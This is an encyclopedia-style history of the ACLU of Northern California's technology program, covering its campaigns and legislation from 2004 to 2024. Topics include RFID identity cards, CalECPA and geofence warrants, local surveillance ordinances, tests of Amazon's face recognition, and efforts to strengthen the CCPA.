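# The ACLU of Northern California's Technology and Civil Liberties Program

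## The program's origins, structure and first campaigns, 2004 to 2013

The ACLU of Northern California's Technology and Civil Liberties Program works on surveillance, privacy, online speech and artificial intelligence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a national organization that defends constitutional rights in court and through lobbying, and its Northern California affiliate's territory includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley. Nicole Ozer, a lawyer, built the program from 2004 and led it until she left in 2025. Its attorneys sue government agencies, help draft state and city laws, and write guides for activists and companies.

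### The affiliate and its Sacramento arm

California has three ACLU affiliates: Northern California, Southern California, and San Diego and Imperial Counties. The Northern California affiliate works alongside a charitable foundation, which brings the lawsuits. The national ACLU, in New York, has its own technology staff.

The ACLU's California affiliates lobby in the state capital through a shared organization. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU California Action*, they set up a joint legislative office in the mid-1960s and later formed ACLU California Action, a 501(c)(4) organization under the federal tax code, to carry on the work. That account gives no date or reason for the change. The reason may have been that tax law limits how much lobbying a 501(c)(3) charity can do but sets no such limit for a 501(c)(4). In 2015 the affiliates' lobbying arm was still called the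 Center for Advocacy & Policy.

Becca Cramer, the center's legislative coordinator, explained that year how a group "sponsors" a bill in California. The sponsor helps write the text, usually with other groups, and a legislator, called the author, carries the bill. The sponsor then meets with legislators, testifies, recruits other supporters and deals with the press. On bills it did not sponsor, ACLU California Action sends legislators its position in writing and testifies in committee. Technology has been a small part of this agenda. The ACLU sponsored 16 bills in 2015, on subjects from charter schools to asset forfeiture, and only CalECPA concerned technology. It generally requires the police to get a warrant for digital data.

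### Ozer, her method and her colleagues

Ozer studied law at Berkeley, earned a certificate in law and technology there, and worked as an intellectual property attorney at the San Francisco firm Morrison & Foerster before joining the ACLU. The affiliate's staff biography, *Nicole Ozer*, describes her method as "integrated advocacy", meaning coordinated work in the courts, in communities, with companies and with policymakers. The idea is that a lawsuit, a city campaign and a bill on the same subject can strengthen one another. She co-wrote a paper on this method during a sabbatical in 2019, then spent a year as interim legal and policy director of the whole affiliate. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025), a paper from a Harvard fellowship, lists her as "Founding Director".

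Chris Conley, a policy attorney, worked with Ozer on the early guides for companies. The main source on later staff is again the ACLU's own biographical pages, including *Matt Cagle*, *Jacob Snow* and *Jennifer Jones*. Cagle came from a small practice that advised startups on privacy and speech. The ACLU credits him with leading the campaign for San Francisco's ban on government use of face recognition, and he was the program's interim director from November 2023 to February 2024. Snow, a former Federal Trade Commission attorney, works on consumer privacy, surveillance and online speech. Jones focuses on surveillance of immigrants and of racial justice movements. Ozer thanked Nick Hidalgo, Cagle and Snow for comments on her history of the right that underlies much of the program's work.

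### A privacy right that reaches companies

The history in *Golden State Sword* (Ozer, 2025) begins with a ballot measure in November 1972, when California voters amended the first section of the state constitution, replacing "men" with "people" and adding "and privacy" to the list of inalienable rights. Kenneth Cory, the assemblymember who wrote the amendment, was worried about computerized data banks and government surveillance. Its supporters told voters in the ballot argument that nothing effectively restrained "the information activities of government and business", and that only a compelling public need should override the new right. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *Strengthen Privacy & Corporate Accountability*, the organization helped lead the campaign for the amendment.

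Federal law protects privacy much less than California's constitution does. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, and Congress has not meaningfully updated the main federal statute on electronic communications since 1986. California's constitutional right to privacy also binds businesses, and it put the burden of justification on whoever wanted to intrude. SCOCAblog's *California's constitutional privacy guarantee needs a reset* recounts how the California Supreme Court applied a compelling-interest test in *White v. Davis* (1975), a case about police surveillance on university campuses. Under that test, the government had to show a very strong reason for the intrusion.

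California's constitutional right to privacy was strong on paper, but the state Supreme Court weakened it in *Hill v. NCAA* (1994), ten years before the program began. Ozer argues that *Hill* rests on premises that do not hold in a digital economy: that private parties threaten privacy less than the government does, that people can take their business elsewhere, and that intrusions on personal information and on personal autonomy deserve different standards. She says the right has been "largely latent" for the past thirty years. The court may revisit the matter, since *The price of privacy in California's data economy* (Daily Journal, April 2026) reported that it had agreed to hear *Yeh v. Twitter*, a case about companies that make money from users' contact information. In its first decade, the program got more from writing the right into bills as a standard than from invoking it in court.

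### Radio chips in school badges

The program's first big campaign began in January 2005, when parents in Sutter, a small town an hour north of Sacramento, wrote to the ACLU of Northern California because their daughters had come home from school with identity badges that seemed to contain computer chips. The badges used radio-frequency identification (RFID). *Rights "Chipped" Away* (Ozer, 2008) explains the technology in some detail. An RFID tag is a chip with an antenna, and it sends its stored data to any compatible reader in range. A passive tag has no battery and turns on when a reader's radio waves reach it, while an active tag has its own power and can broadcast over several hundred feet. With either kind, the person carrying the tag gets no sign that someone has read it.

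The distance from which a tag could be read was disputed, and Ozer's article is careless about it. Its main text reports that State Department tests read short-range passive tags from more than twenty feet away, but the government report cited in the footnote gives twenty-four inches, for a card with an intended range of four inches. Security researchers did read a tag from sixty-nine feet at a hacker conference in 2005.

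The badges came from InCom, a local company whose founders taught at the high school. InCom supplied the system free, gave the school a couple of thousand dollars, and promised the district royalties on later sales. The ACLU's *Parents and Civil Liberties Groups Urge Northern California School District to Terminate* (2005) records that on February 7 the affiliate and two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged the district to stop. Eight days later InCom announced at a packed meeting that it was withdrawing, which ended the use of the badges after four weeks. "Nobody on this campus knows every student," the disappointed superintendent told reporters, according to Fox News' *School Ditches Student-Tracking Badges*. The school board then tabled its discussion, so the parents won without the board adopting a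 rule.

State Senator Joe Simitian, a Democrat from Palo Alto, introduced his first bill, SB 682, with the ACLU, EFF and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as sponsors. It would have banned contactless chips from a range of public identity documents. The bill stalled in an Assembly committee, and in September 2005 its contents moved into another bill, SB 768. After months of talks with the industry, a set of security standards had replaced the ban. According to the ACLU of Northern California, a card could transmit no personal information beyond a unique number, the data had to be encrypted, card and reader had to authenticate each other, and the holder had to authorize each reading. The issuing agency would have to tell people that their card contained a chip and where the readers were. Secretly reading someone's card, or "skimming", would become a crime.

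The sponsors backed the argument with demonstrations. In August 2006 the security researcher Jonathan Westhues copied a legislator's entry card with a homemade antenna and a laptop, then walked through a members-only door of the Capitol. The next year a security firm, IOActive, planned to show how a device with twenty dollars' worth of parts could clone common building access cards. HID, which made the cards, threatened a patent claim, and the ACLU of Northern California helped the firm give a modified talk.

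SB 768 passed the Senate 30 to 7 and the Assembly 49 to 26, and two large industry associations had moved from opposition to neutrality. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it on September 30, 2006, calling it premature because the federal government had yet to set technical standards for driver's licenses under the Real ID Act. EFF replied that the lack of federal standards was the reason states should act first. Early in 2007 the Department of Homeland Security recommended a printed barcode for licenses in its draft rules, so neither the conflict of standards that the governor feared nor the chipped license that the sponsors feared had come about. The department's stated reason was that nobody had shown a need to read licenses at a distance, but Ozer gave some of the credit to privacy groups, technologists and legislators.

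Simitian came back with the proposal in pieces.

| Bill | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 362 | Ban forced implanting of RFID tags in people | Governor signed it in 2007 |
| SB 30 | Set security standards for chips in government IDs | Senate passed it 33 to 3 in 2007; stalled in the Assembly |
| SB 29 | Require parents' consent for RFID badges at school | Governor vetoed it in 2008 |
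| SB 31 | Make it a crime to skim an identity document | Governor signed it in 2008 |

SB 31 passed the Assembly 77 to 0. It set a penalty of up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $1,500, or both. RFID Journal's *Schwarzenegger Signs Anti-Skimming RFID Measure But Vetoes Bill on School IDs* (2008) noted that the American Electronics Association supported the bill this time. The bill posed little risk to industry because it punishes people who read cards without permission and places no requirements on the agencies that issue the cards or the companies that make them. Ozer (2008), in *Governor Signs RFID Bill*, admitted that offenders would be hard to catch because a tag can be read from a distance. SB 29 addressed the Sutter parents' complaint most directly, but Schwarzenegger vetoed it, saying that he favored parental consent but would leave the decision to school districts.

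### dotRights and the privacy of reading

By 2010 the program was focusing more on the records that online services keep about their users. It published papers that year on cloud computing, location services and digital books, and Ozer developed an online privacy campaign called Demand Your dotRights, which the ACLU describes as national. She stated its aims in the subtitle of a 2012 law review article, *Building a Social Movement and Creating Corporate Change*. But in *People Power and Advancing Rights, Justice, and Democracy in the AI Age*, a 2026 article for the AFT, a teachers' union, she acknowledged that privacy advocates had been unable in recent decades to gather the power needed to update the law properly.

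The program's campaign for reader privacy was narrower and led to a law. California already kept public library records confidential, but people who bought or browsed books online had no comparable protection. Senator Leland Yee of San Francisco introduced SB 602, the Reader Privacy Act, which the ACLU and EFF sponsored. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on October 2, 2011, and it took effect the following January.

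The demands on the police in the California Legislature's *Reader Privacy Act* (2011) go well beyond an ordinary warrant. Officers need a court order, and before issuing it the judge must find:

- probable cause to believe that the records are relevant evidence, together with one of the usual statutory grounds for a search warrant;
- a compelling interest in obtaining them;
- no less intrusive way to get the same information.

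The bookseller must be notified beforehand and have a chance to contest the order. The reader must be notified when officers carry it out, unless a judge allows a delay of up to 90 days. Other state and local agencies, and private parties in lawsuits, do not have to show probable cause but must meet the other two tests. In those cases, the reader gets at least 35 days to contest the order before the seller hands anything over. The compelling-interest test comes from *White v. Davis*. The Act makes it binding by statute on private litigants as well as the state, so a reader can rely on it without first winning a constitutional case.

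The Act still lets a seller disclose records without an order in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or when the seller believes in good faith that the records are evidence of a crime against itself or the reader. The ban on using improperly obtained records covers civil and administrative proceedings but not criminal trials. A seller that knowingly breaks the rules owes the reader at most $500 per violation, and public prosecutors can seek up to $500 more. Sellers must publish yearly counts of the demands they receive only if they disclosed the records of more than 30 people. The Act's definition of a book excludes newspapers and magazines. MediaPost's *New California Privacy Bill Raises Questions About Bloggers*, by contrast, reported a law professor's warning that the Act might be broad enough to impose duties on individual bloggers.

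SB 602 had a far easier passage than the RFID bills. The Senate approved it unanimously in May 2011, with no registered opposition, according to an Associated Press report cited in *California* (Price 2011). Google and the industry group TechNet supported it. One likely reason is that the Act requires little of booksellers beyond record-keeping and gives them firm legal grounds for refusing the police.

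### The business case for privacy

The program had been trying to win over companies for some time. *Privacy & Free Speech: It's Good for Business* (2009), published by the ACLU of Northern California, is a guide for firms designing new products, funded partly from settlements of consumer lawsuits. It offers practical tips and describes how companies including Google, Yahoo!, Comcast and AT&T handled privacy or speech problems, well or badly. When the ACLU of Northern California released the guide, it argued that firms that neglect users' rights later face bad publicity, lawsuits and government investigations. Another of the guide's cases is ChoicePoint, a data broker that Ozer had already cited in her RFID article for selling files on people that ranged from motor vehicle and police records to employment screening.

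The first edition of the collection had dozens of cases. The third, which Ozer (2016) announced in *New ACLU Guide*, had more than 100 and came with tools to help companies publish reports on government demands for data. The ACLU of Northern California's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for the People* now puts the number at over 150.

Evidence that companies acted on the advice is hard to find. Calo's *Privacy And Free Speech (ACLU No. Cal. Primer)* (2009), a short notice on a Stanford blog, welcomed the first edition, which shows that specialists noticed it. A longer list of cases shows only that companies' conduct kept producing examples. Cases that editors pick to illustrate a thesis also cannot show how often protecting privacy is profitable. Ozer's own later work weakens the thesis. In her 2026 article, she writes that the dominant technology companies collect personal information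 on a vast scale and "profit richly" from it, and she proposes laws that forbid some of the collection outright. The ACLU of Northern California has moved some way in that direction on *Privacy & Free Speech*, a more recent page promoting the guide, where it urges companies to build privacy into their business models as well as their products.

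## Police surveillance: warrants, local ordinances and face recognition, 2014 to 2024

### Three vetoes and a two-thirds vote

The Reader Privacy Act protected records about books, but police could still get most other digital records without a warrant. State Senator Mark Leno, a San Francisco Democrat, tried to change that with three bills. Governor Brown, who had signed the reader law, vetoed them all. SB 914, vetoed in 2011, would have required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. SB 1434, which the ACLU and EFF sponsored, would have required one for location data. The Assembly passed it 63 to 11, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Brown wrote that he was "not convinced" the bill balanced police needs against privacy. He instead signed a bill from the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office that let officers apply for a warrant to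 put a GPS tracker on a car. EFF complained that the bill did not require them to do so. Courthouse News counted the veto of Leno's 2013 bill, SB 467, as the third such veto in three years.

In 2014 the US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search a phone, which applied the main rule of SB 914 nationwide. The next year Leno introduced a much broader bill, SB 178, with a Republican co-author, Joel Anderson. It became CalECPA. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Bill Analysis* (2015) names the ACLU and the state's newspaper publishers as the bill's source and lists Apple, Google, Facebook and Twitter among its supporters. The California District Attorneys Association and the sheriffs' association opposed it. According to the National Law Review's *California SB 178 Seeks to Apply Warrant Requirement to Electronic Devices*, the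 prosecutors argued that the bill conflicted with existing law on warrants and wiretaps and forced police to destroy evidence.

CalECPA needed a two-thirds vote in each house because a 1982 ballot measure wrote a "Right to Truth-in-Evidence" into the state constitution, which requires that margin for any law that lets courts exclude relevant evidence from criminal cases. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 13, three votes more than the 54 required, and the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2015) dates Brown's signature to October 8, 2015. Legislators had by then softened the March version, which made unlawfully obtained data inadmissible outright and required agencies to report yearly to the Attorney General on their demands for data. The version summarized in the California Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2015) that September left it to the affected person to ask a court to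 suppress the data, and it did not require a general yearly report.

### How CalECPA works

CalECPA covers every state and local government body in California, including public schools and hospitals, but not federal agencies. It protects the contents of messages and data about who wrote to whom, when, from where and from which internet address. It also protects anything stored on a phone or other device. It does not protect "subscriber information", which the ACLU of Northern California's *California Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA)* lists as name, address, phone number, email address, account number, and length and type of service. Police can still get those details with a subpoena, a demand that usually needs no judge's approval.

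Otherwise, criminal investigators normally need a warrant. The law as enacted in 2015, printed in Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015), required each warrant to specify the time period it covered. The warrant also had to specify, "as appropriate and reasonable", whose data police wanted, what kind of data, and from which apps or services. A later amendment applied the same qualifier to the time period, which gives judges more discretion. The warrant must also order police to seal any information they collect that is unrelated to its purpose, and they need another court order to look at it. A judge may appoint a special master, an outsider who checks that police get only the data they need.

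Officers may search a device without a warrant in these situations:

- The person entitled to possess it specifically consents, or the owner does after reporting it lost or stolen.
- Officers believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.
- They believe in good faith that the device is lost, stolen or abandoned, and they look only for a way to identify or contact its owner.
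- They seize it from a prisoner, or find it unattended in an area open to prisoners and have no reason to think it belongs to a visitor.

After an emergency search, the agency has three days to ask a court for approval. If the judge finds there was no emergency, the agency must destroy the data at once. Companies may hand over communications voluntarily where other laws allow it. The agency must generally delete those communications within 90 days unless the sender or recipient consents or a court lets it keep them.

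The agency must notify the target when it carries out the warrant. A judge can postpone the notice for up to 90 days at a time if, for example, it might endanger the investigation. Under the rules in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), an agency with no identified target instead sends the information to the state Department of Justice, which must publish it within 90 days. Enforcement depends mostly on defendants. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 1546.4* sets out their right to ask a court to suppress data obtained in violation of CalECPA or the Fourth Amendment. The Attorney General can also sue an agency to make it comply, and the target or the company that receives a warrant can challenge it.

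### A geofence warrant in court

A geofence warrant orders a company to identify phones that were in a given place at a given time, whereas an ordinary warrant seeks data about a known suspect. In *People v. Meza* (2023), the California Court of Appeal became the first court to test a geofence warrant against CalECPA. In March 2019, someone shot Adbadalla Thabet outside a bank in Paramount, near Los Angeles, where he was about to deposit cash from several gas stations. Video showed two cars following him that morning, but nobody could read their license plates. A sheriff's detective got a warrant ordering Google to search its users' location records for six places Thabet had been.

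The warrant laid out three steps. Google would first list, without names, every device recorded in the six areas at the relevant times. Investigators would then discard irrelevant devices and could request more location data for the rest, even from outside those areas and times. Finally, investigators could have Google identify any device they chose without returning to a judge. Google objected to the volume of results, and a sheriff's analyst agreed to take only devices that had been in at least two of the areas, which left eight accounts. Further warrants on two of them led to Daniel Meza and Walter Meneses, who were convicted of murder on their pleas.

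The court found the warrant violated the Fourth Amendment. It covered a total of more than 20 acres and over five hours. This included Thabet's whole apartment building early in the morning, although nothing suggested the suspects had left their cars there. At one gas station the search began 90 minutes before Thabet was thought to have arrived. But the court allowed the evidence under the "good faith" exception, which applies when officers reasonably rely on a warrant that later proves defective. In early 2019 no court had published a ruling on geofence warrants.

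The court then held that the same warrant complied with CalECPA. The judges reasoned that investigators had described their targets as precisely as they could, and that the law's notice rules allow for warrants without an identified target. They also held that a Fourth Amendment violation does not automatically violate the state law. This last holding mattered most to the defendants, who argued that CalECPA has no good-faith exception. If they were right, a CalECPA violation could have kept the evidence out. Because the court found no violation, it did not decide whether the law has such an exception.

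In its *Letter of Amici Curiae in Support of Petition for Review* (2023), the ACLU of Northern California, with the national ACLU and its Southern California affiliate, told the state Supreme Court that the lower court had misread CalECPA. The law requires a warrant to comply with "all other provisions of California and federal law", so the ACLU reasoned that an unconstitutional warrant necessarily violates it. The letter also argued that the warrant targeted no particular accounts, since Google had to search the location records of millions of users to answer it. The first argument is stronger. The second is harder to reconcile with the notice rule for warrants without an identified target, which the ACLU had helped to pass.

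The California Supreme Court declined to hear *Meza* in August 2023, so the decision remained binding on the state's trial courts. At the Lectern's *Two-justice dissenting statement advocates for hearing geofence warrant case* (2023) reports that Justice Goodwin Liu, joined by Justice Kelli Evans, agreed with the ACLU that a warrant that violates federal law also violates CalECPA. Liu saw plausible arguments on both sides about good faith. In *Price v. Superior Court* (California Courts, 2023), another geofence case, an appellate panel held that the government had violated CalECPA's notice rules but that the evidence did not have to be suppressed.

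In 2019 the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department got a warrant for the entire contents of one named person's Google account. The ACLU of Northern California filed a brief supporting a challenge to the warrant. The court threw out the warrant and ordered the department to destroy the data.

Federal law has since moved closer to the ACLU's view. The US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* on June 29, 2026 that police conduct a search when they obtain even a few hours of a phone's location history from a technology company. The Court left open whether a geofence warrant can be valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that Google now keeps location history on users' devices, so a similar demand to Google would produce nothing, but that many other apps still collect such data. The decision does not settle whether CalECPA has a good-faith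 exception.

### Making cities vote before they buy

In November 2014, the program took up whether cities should own drones or license plate readers at all, a question that warrant laws do not settle. Its guide, the ACLU of California's *Making Smart Decisions About Surveillance* (2014), warned local officials that surveillance could cost more and achieve less than vendors promised. The guide's centerpiece was a model ordinance. Ozer argued at the launch that federal grants let police bypass the usual oversight by city councils. According to the ACLU of Southern California's *ACLU Launches CA Campaign to Curb Surveillance*, two local politicians planned to introduce the ordinance, including Joe Simitian, who had written the RFID bills and was by then a Santa Clara County supervisor.

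The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (2014) requires a police department that wants a drone to get the council's approval before applying for a grant. At least 45 days before the public hearing, the department submits an impact report on how the drone works, where it will fly, what it will cost and how it may affect civil liberties. It also submits a draft policy on who may use the drone, for what, how long the department keeps the footage and who else can see it. The council publishes both documents at least 30 days before the hearing. It may approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal protects civil rights.

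The department then reports every year on use, complaints, costs and results, and the council must stop or change the program if the benefits no longer justify it. Equipment that the city already owns goes through a similar review. Any resident can sue over a violation, and a willful or reckless violation is a misdemeanor punishable by up to six months in jail. The ordinance does not ban any technology, so a council can still approve one it likes after a thorough hearing.

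Santa Clara County adopted an ordinance of this kind in 2016, and Davis, Berkeley and Oakland followed in the spring of 2018. The ACLU of Southern California reported that Santa Clara County had used its law to scrutinize several technologies, though this does not show that the reviews changed any decision. It also reported that Alameda, Culver City and San Pablo rejected license plate readers in 2018 after news that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had access to a national database of drivers' locations. None of the three was on its list of places with an ordinance, so public attention could be enough to stop a purchase without one.

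The program advises activists to start by finding out what surveillance technology the police have. *Fighting Local Surveillance* (Cagle and Rosenberg, 2020), a toolkit written with the activist group Oakland Privacy, recommends reading council agendas, following federal grants and filing public records requests. In 2014 an ACLU intern searching hundreds of pages for a San Jose council meeting found a drone purchase that neither the council nor the public had known about. In 2015 an ACLU member noticed Fresno police promoting their social media surveillance software in the local press. Records requests then showed that police around the state were using such software to track Black Lives Matter activists, and Facebook, Instagram and Twitter changed their policies. The toolkit also describes how BART, the Bay Area transit agency, proposed a multimillion-dollar surveillance network after a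 killing on a platform in 2018. A coalition objected, and BART dropped the plan and adopted a surveillance ordinance. By April 2020 more than a dozen US cities and counties had such laws.

### SB 21 and SB 1186

City-by-city campaigns are slow and leave out places where nobody organizes. State Senator Jerry Hill, a Democrat from San Mateo, tried twice to impose the same basic rule on police and sheriffs across California. Ozer wrote on the ACLU of Southern California's website that the state was close to passing Hill's first bill, SB 21, and called for it to pass without further amendments. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in September 2017.

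Hill's next bill, SB 1186, would have required public debate and a vote of local elected leaders before police acquired new surveillance technology. It passed the Senate in 2018. By then, the program was arguing for the bill by tying local police databases directly to the Trump administration's deportations, as Cagle did in the ACLU of Northern California's *California Assembly Privacy Committee Approves Legislation Requiring Community Oversight of Law Enforcement*. That August, the bill died in the same committee as SB 21.

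Police and sheriffs' groups had opposed both bills, arguing that publishing details of their equipment would show criminals how to avoid it, and that the reports and hearings would cost money and delay useful purchases. The cost is real, since the model ordinance requires a report, a policy and a yearly review for each technology. The secrecy argument is weaker, because disclosing what a department owns and who may use it does not reveal whom it is watching. Appropriations committees can hold a bill without a recorded vote or an explanation, so it is hard to tell which argument defeated these two.

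### The Rekognition tests

According to the ACLU of Northern California, Cagle uncovered Amazon's sale of face recognition to police through public records requests. The product, Rekognition, compares a face with those in a database and gives each possible match a similarity score. The customer sets a threshold, and the software reports only matches that score above it. Lowering the threshold produces more false matches but misses fewer true ones.

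In July 2018 Jacob Snow published the results of a test of Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition software, that cost $12.33 to run. The ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for the face of every member of Congress, using Amazon's default threshold of 80 percent. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members with people in the arrest photos. Nearly 40 percent of the false matches were people of color, who made up about 20 percent of Congress. That is about eleven people, when a proportional share would have been five or six. The gap is worrying, but the sample is small.

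Amazon objected to the ACLU's use of an 80 percent threshold, saying that this was fine for recognizing everyday objects but that police should use 99 percent. It said its own test at 99 percent, with a much larger set of photos, had produced no false matches for members of Congress. The ACLU answered that 80 percent was the default setting and that nothing in the product required police to change it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, an early customer, later told reporters that it used no threshold.

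The ACLU repeated the test in August 2019 on California's 120 state legislators, again using 25,000 arrest photos and Rekognition's default setting. The software falsely matched 26 of them, more than half of whom were people of color. One was Phil Ting, a San Francisco assemblymember who was carrying a bill on face recognition. Amazon made the same objection as before. The two tests measured the software Amazon sold in 2018 and 2019, so they cannot show how accurate today's software is. Amazon paused sales of Rekognition to police for face recognition in June 2020 and later extended the pause indefinitely.

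Wrongful arrests have since provided better evidence of the harm. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Another company's software had matched a blurry store video with his old driver's license photo. Police then put the photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. Several similar cases have come to light, most involving Black people. These cases show that a human check can fail when the software has already chosen a lookalike, but not how often such arrests happen.

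### Bans, a moratorium and bills the program fought

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in May 2019 to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. It was the first such ban in the United States, and Cagle led the campaign for it. The same law required the board's approval for other surveillance technology, along the lines of the model ordinance. It did not bind private businesses or federal agencies. Within months the board had to amend it so that city employees could keep phones that unlock with a face. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run face searches for them several times since the ban.

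Ting's bill, AB 1215, signed in October 2019, barred police statewide from using face recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. The ACLU, which sponsored the bill, argued that cameras meant to hold officers accountable should not become a tool for tracking the public. The law expired on January 1, 2023, after three years in effect.

In between, the program fought AB 2261, a bill by Assemblymember Ed Chau that would have regulated face recognition more broadly. It would have set conditions for companies and government agencies using the technology, such as notice, testing and human review of important decisions. Microsoft supported the bill. The ACLU and its allies argued that it would weaken the case for local bans and legitimize a technology that governments should not use at all. The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill in June 2020.

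Two kinds of bill followed the end of the moratorium:

| Bill | What it would do | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1034 (Wilson) | Ban biometric surveillance on police body cameras until 2027 | Chapter 803 of 2024 |
| AB 642 (Ting) | Set minimum standards for police face recognition | Died in Assembly Appropriations |
| AB 1814 (Ting) | Bar police and judges from relying on a match alone | Died in Senate Appropriations |

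The outcomes come from the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. If its entry for AB 1034 is correct, the ban became law again, but accounts of the bill usually describe it as a failed renewal, and the entry may be a mistake.

Ting, who wrote the moratorium, disagreed with the ACLU over AB 1814. The bill would have prohibited police from making an arrest or search solely because of a face recognition match, and judges from issuing a warrant on that basis alone. Ting thought some limit was better than none now that AB 1215 had expired. The ACLU opposed the bill, and Williams and two other wrongly arrested men spoke out against it. The rule would probably not have protected Williams, because the police had a lineup as well as a match. This is a strong objection to the bill as a safeguard, but a weaker reason to prefer no statewide rule, which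 is what California had if AB 1034 did fail.

### Proposition E

In March 2024, about 54 percent of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, a measure Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot to loosen the city's limits on police surveillance. Breed and her allies argued that paperwork and slow approvals kept officers off the street while the city struggled with car break-ins and organized shoplifting, and that drones could follow a suspect more safely than a speeding police car. The ACLU of Northern California campaigned against the measure, warning that it would let police experiment on residents without oversight.

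The measure made it easier for police to use drones and install public cameras. It also let them use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy to the Board of Supervisors. Under the 2019 law, the board had to approve the policy first.

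## Consumer privacy and artificial intelligence in Sacramento, 2018 to 2024

### Attorneys and advocates

While the program fought over police surveillance, it also tried to strengthen the CCPA, California's general law on businesses' use of personal information. It added artificial intelligence to its agenda in Sacramento a few years later. The program's attorneys and the legislative advocates at ACLU California Action did this work.

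Becca Cramer-Mowder, the same Becca Cramer who explained sponsored bills in 2015, was the advocate for privacy and technology. According to ACLU California Action's *Becca Cramer-Mowder*, she joined the legislative team in 2013, after working for several United Methodist churches and on a campaign against a ballot measure on parental notification. She also covered LGBTQ rights and the rights of people living with HIV, and ran the office's internship program.

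She lists two achievements in this field: bringing racial and economic justice into the analysis of privacy bills, and stopping prominent bills that would have expanded surveillance. She does not name the bills, but they probably include those to authorize government face recognition. The ACLU of Northern California's *Becca Cramer-Mowder* page features an article celebrating the third defeat of such a bill in five years.

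The program's attorneys often spoke for the ACLU in public. Chris Conley responded to the press when a privacy bill died in 2019, and Jacob Snow wrote in favor of another. They probably also did much of the legal analysis and drafting, since they knew the subject best. But legislative committees record organizations' positions and seldom record who within an organization wrote an amendment or had the final say.

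The nonprofit news organization CalMatters keeps a database of hearing testimony, but its page *American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)* covers only 2015 to 2018 and 2023 onward, so it lists no witnesses for the privacy and face recognition bills of 2019 and 2020. Its latest entries, from 2025 and 2026, list two other advocates, Aubrey Rodriguez and George Parampathu, mostly at hearings on public safety.

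### Two attempts to strengthen the CCPA

The program had tried to pass a consumer privacy law five years before the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). An older statute, nicknamed Shine the Light, let Californians ask businesses to disclose who had received their details for direct marketing. In 2013, the ACLU of Northern California developed and sponsored the Right to Know Act to extend this to online advertisers, data brokers and other third parties. The bill failed, but the ACLU says the CCPA used some of its basic concepts, and the CCPA also lets people find out what information a company has about them. The immediate cause of the CCPA was a privacy measure backed by Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer who had gathered enough signatures to put it on the 2018 ballot. The Legislature passed the CCPA that June in return for his withdrawing the measure.

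The CCPA lets people see and delete the information a business holds about them and tell the business to stop selling it. Ozer complained at the time that legislators had drafted the law hastily and would need to fix it. A company could sell someone's data until the person objected, and people could sue only over certain data breaches. The Attorney General enforced the rest, but first had to give a company 30 days to "cure" a violation.

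In 2019 Buffy Wicks, a newly elected assemblymember from Oakland, introduced AB 1760, which its supporters called Privacy for All. The bill would have reversed the CCPA's default. A weather app would have had to ask users before sharing their locations, whereas the CCPA let it sell the data to anyone until users found and clicked the opt-out link. The difference is large because most people never change a default. The bill would also have let people sue companies that violated their rights. Snow argued in an article for the ACLU of Northern California that privacy should not depend on what people look like or how much money they have. Cramer-Mowder says she brought this kind of economic argument to privacy bills, though her part in this one is undocumented. The ACLU also publicized a poll in which 94 percent of likely voters supported the bill, but the results of polls on unfamiliar bills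 depend heavily on how the question describes them.

The other bill, SB 561, would have changed how the CCPA was enforced but not its default. State Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson carried it at the request of Attorney General Xavier Becerra, whose office lacked the staff to enforce the whole law alone. The bill would have let people sue over any violation of the CCPA and removed the 30-day cure period. According to ACLU of Northern California's *California Legislature Caves to Big Tech Pressure Again*, the cure period let companies escape all consequences after the damage was done. For example, a company that had ignored thousands of opt-out requests could avoid any penalty by starting to honor them once the Attorney General complained.

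Business groups replied that private lawsuits would enrich lawyers and punish honest mistakes under a law that had not yet taken effect and still lacked regulations. They had a point about the size of the damages. The CCPA sets damages for data breaches at $100 to $750 per person, and SB 561 would have applied the same amounts to other violations. A company with a million California customers could then have owed at least $100 million for a faulty opt-out link on its website. Lower damages for minor violations would have met this objection without leaving all enforcement to one office.

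Neither bill reached a floor vote. AB 1760 died in the Assembly Privacy Committee in April 2019, and the Senate Appropriations Committee held SB 561 the next month. Conley called this "a clear and unprecedented takeover of the legislature by tech industry interests".

During the session, the ACLU and its allies were better at blocking bills than at passing them. The ACLU listed seven industry-backed bills that it opposed because they would weaken the CCPA, and only two became law. AB 25 exempted most information about employees, at first for one year, and AB 1564 let online-only businesses take privacy requests by email instead of providing a toll-free number. AB 873, which would have narrowed the definition of personal information, failed in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It must have helped the ACLU that Jackson, who wrote SB 561, chaired that committee.

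### Proposition 24

Mactaggart returned in 2020 with Proposition 24, a ballot measure to expand the CCPA. It gave people the right to limit the use of sensitive information, such as their race, health or precise location. It also created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce the rules. The ACLU of Northern California opposed the measure, saying it was full of loopholes and left people to protect themselves from powerful companies. It also objected that companies still would not need permission to collect and share most data, and that people still could not sue over most violations.

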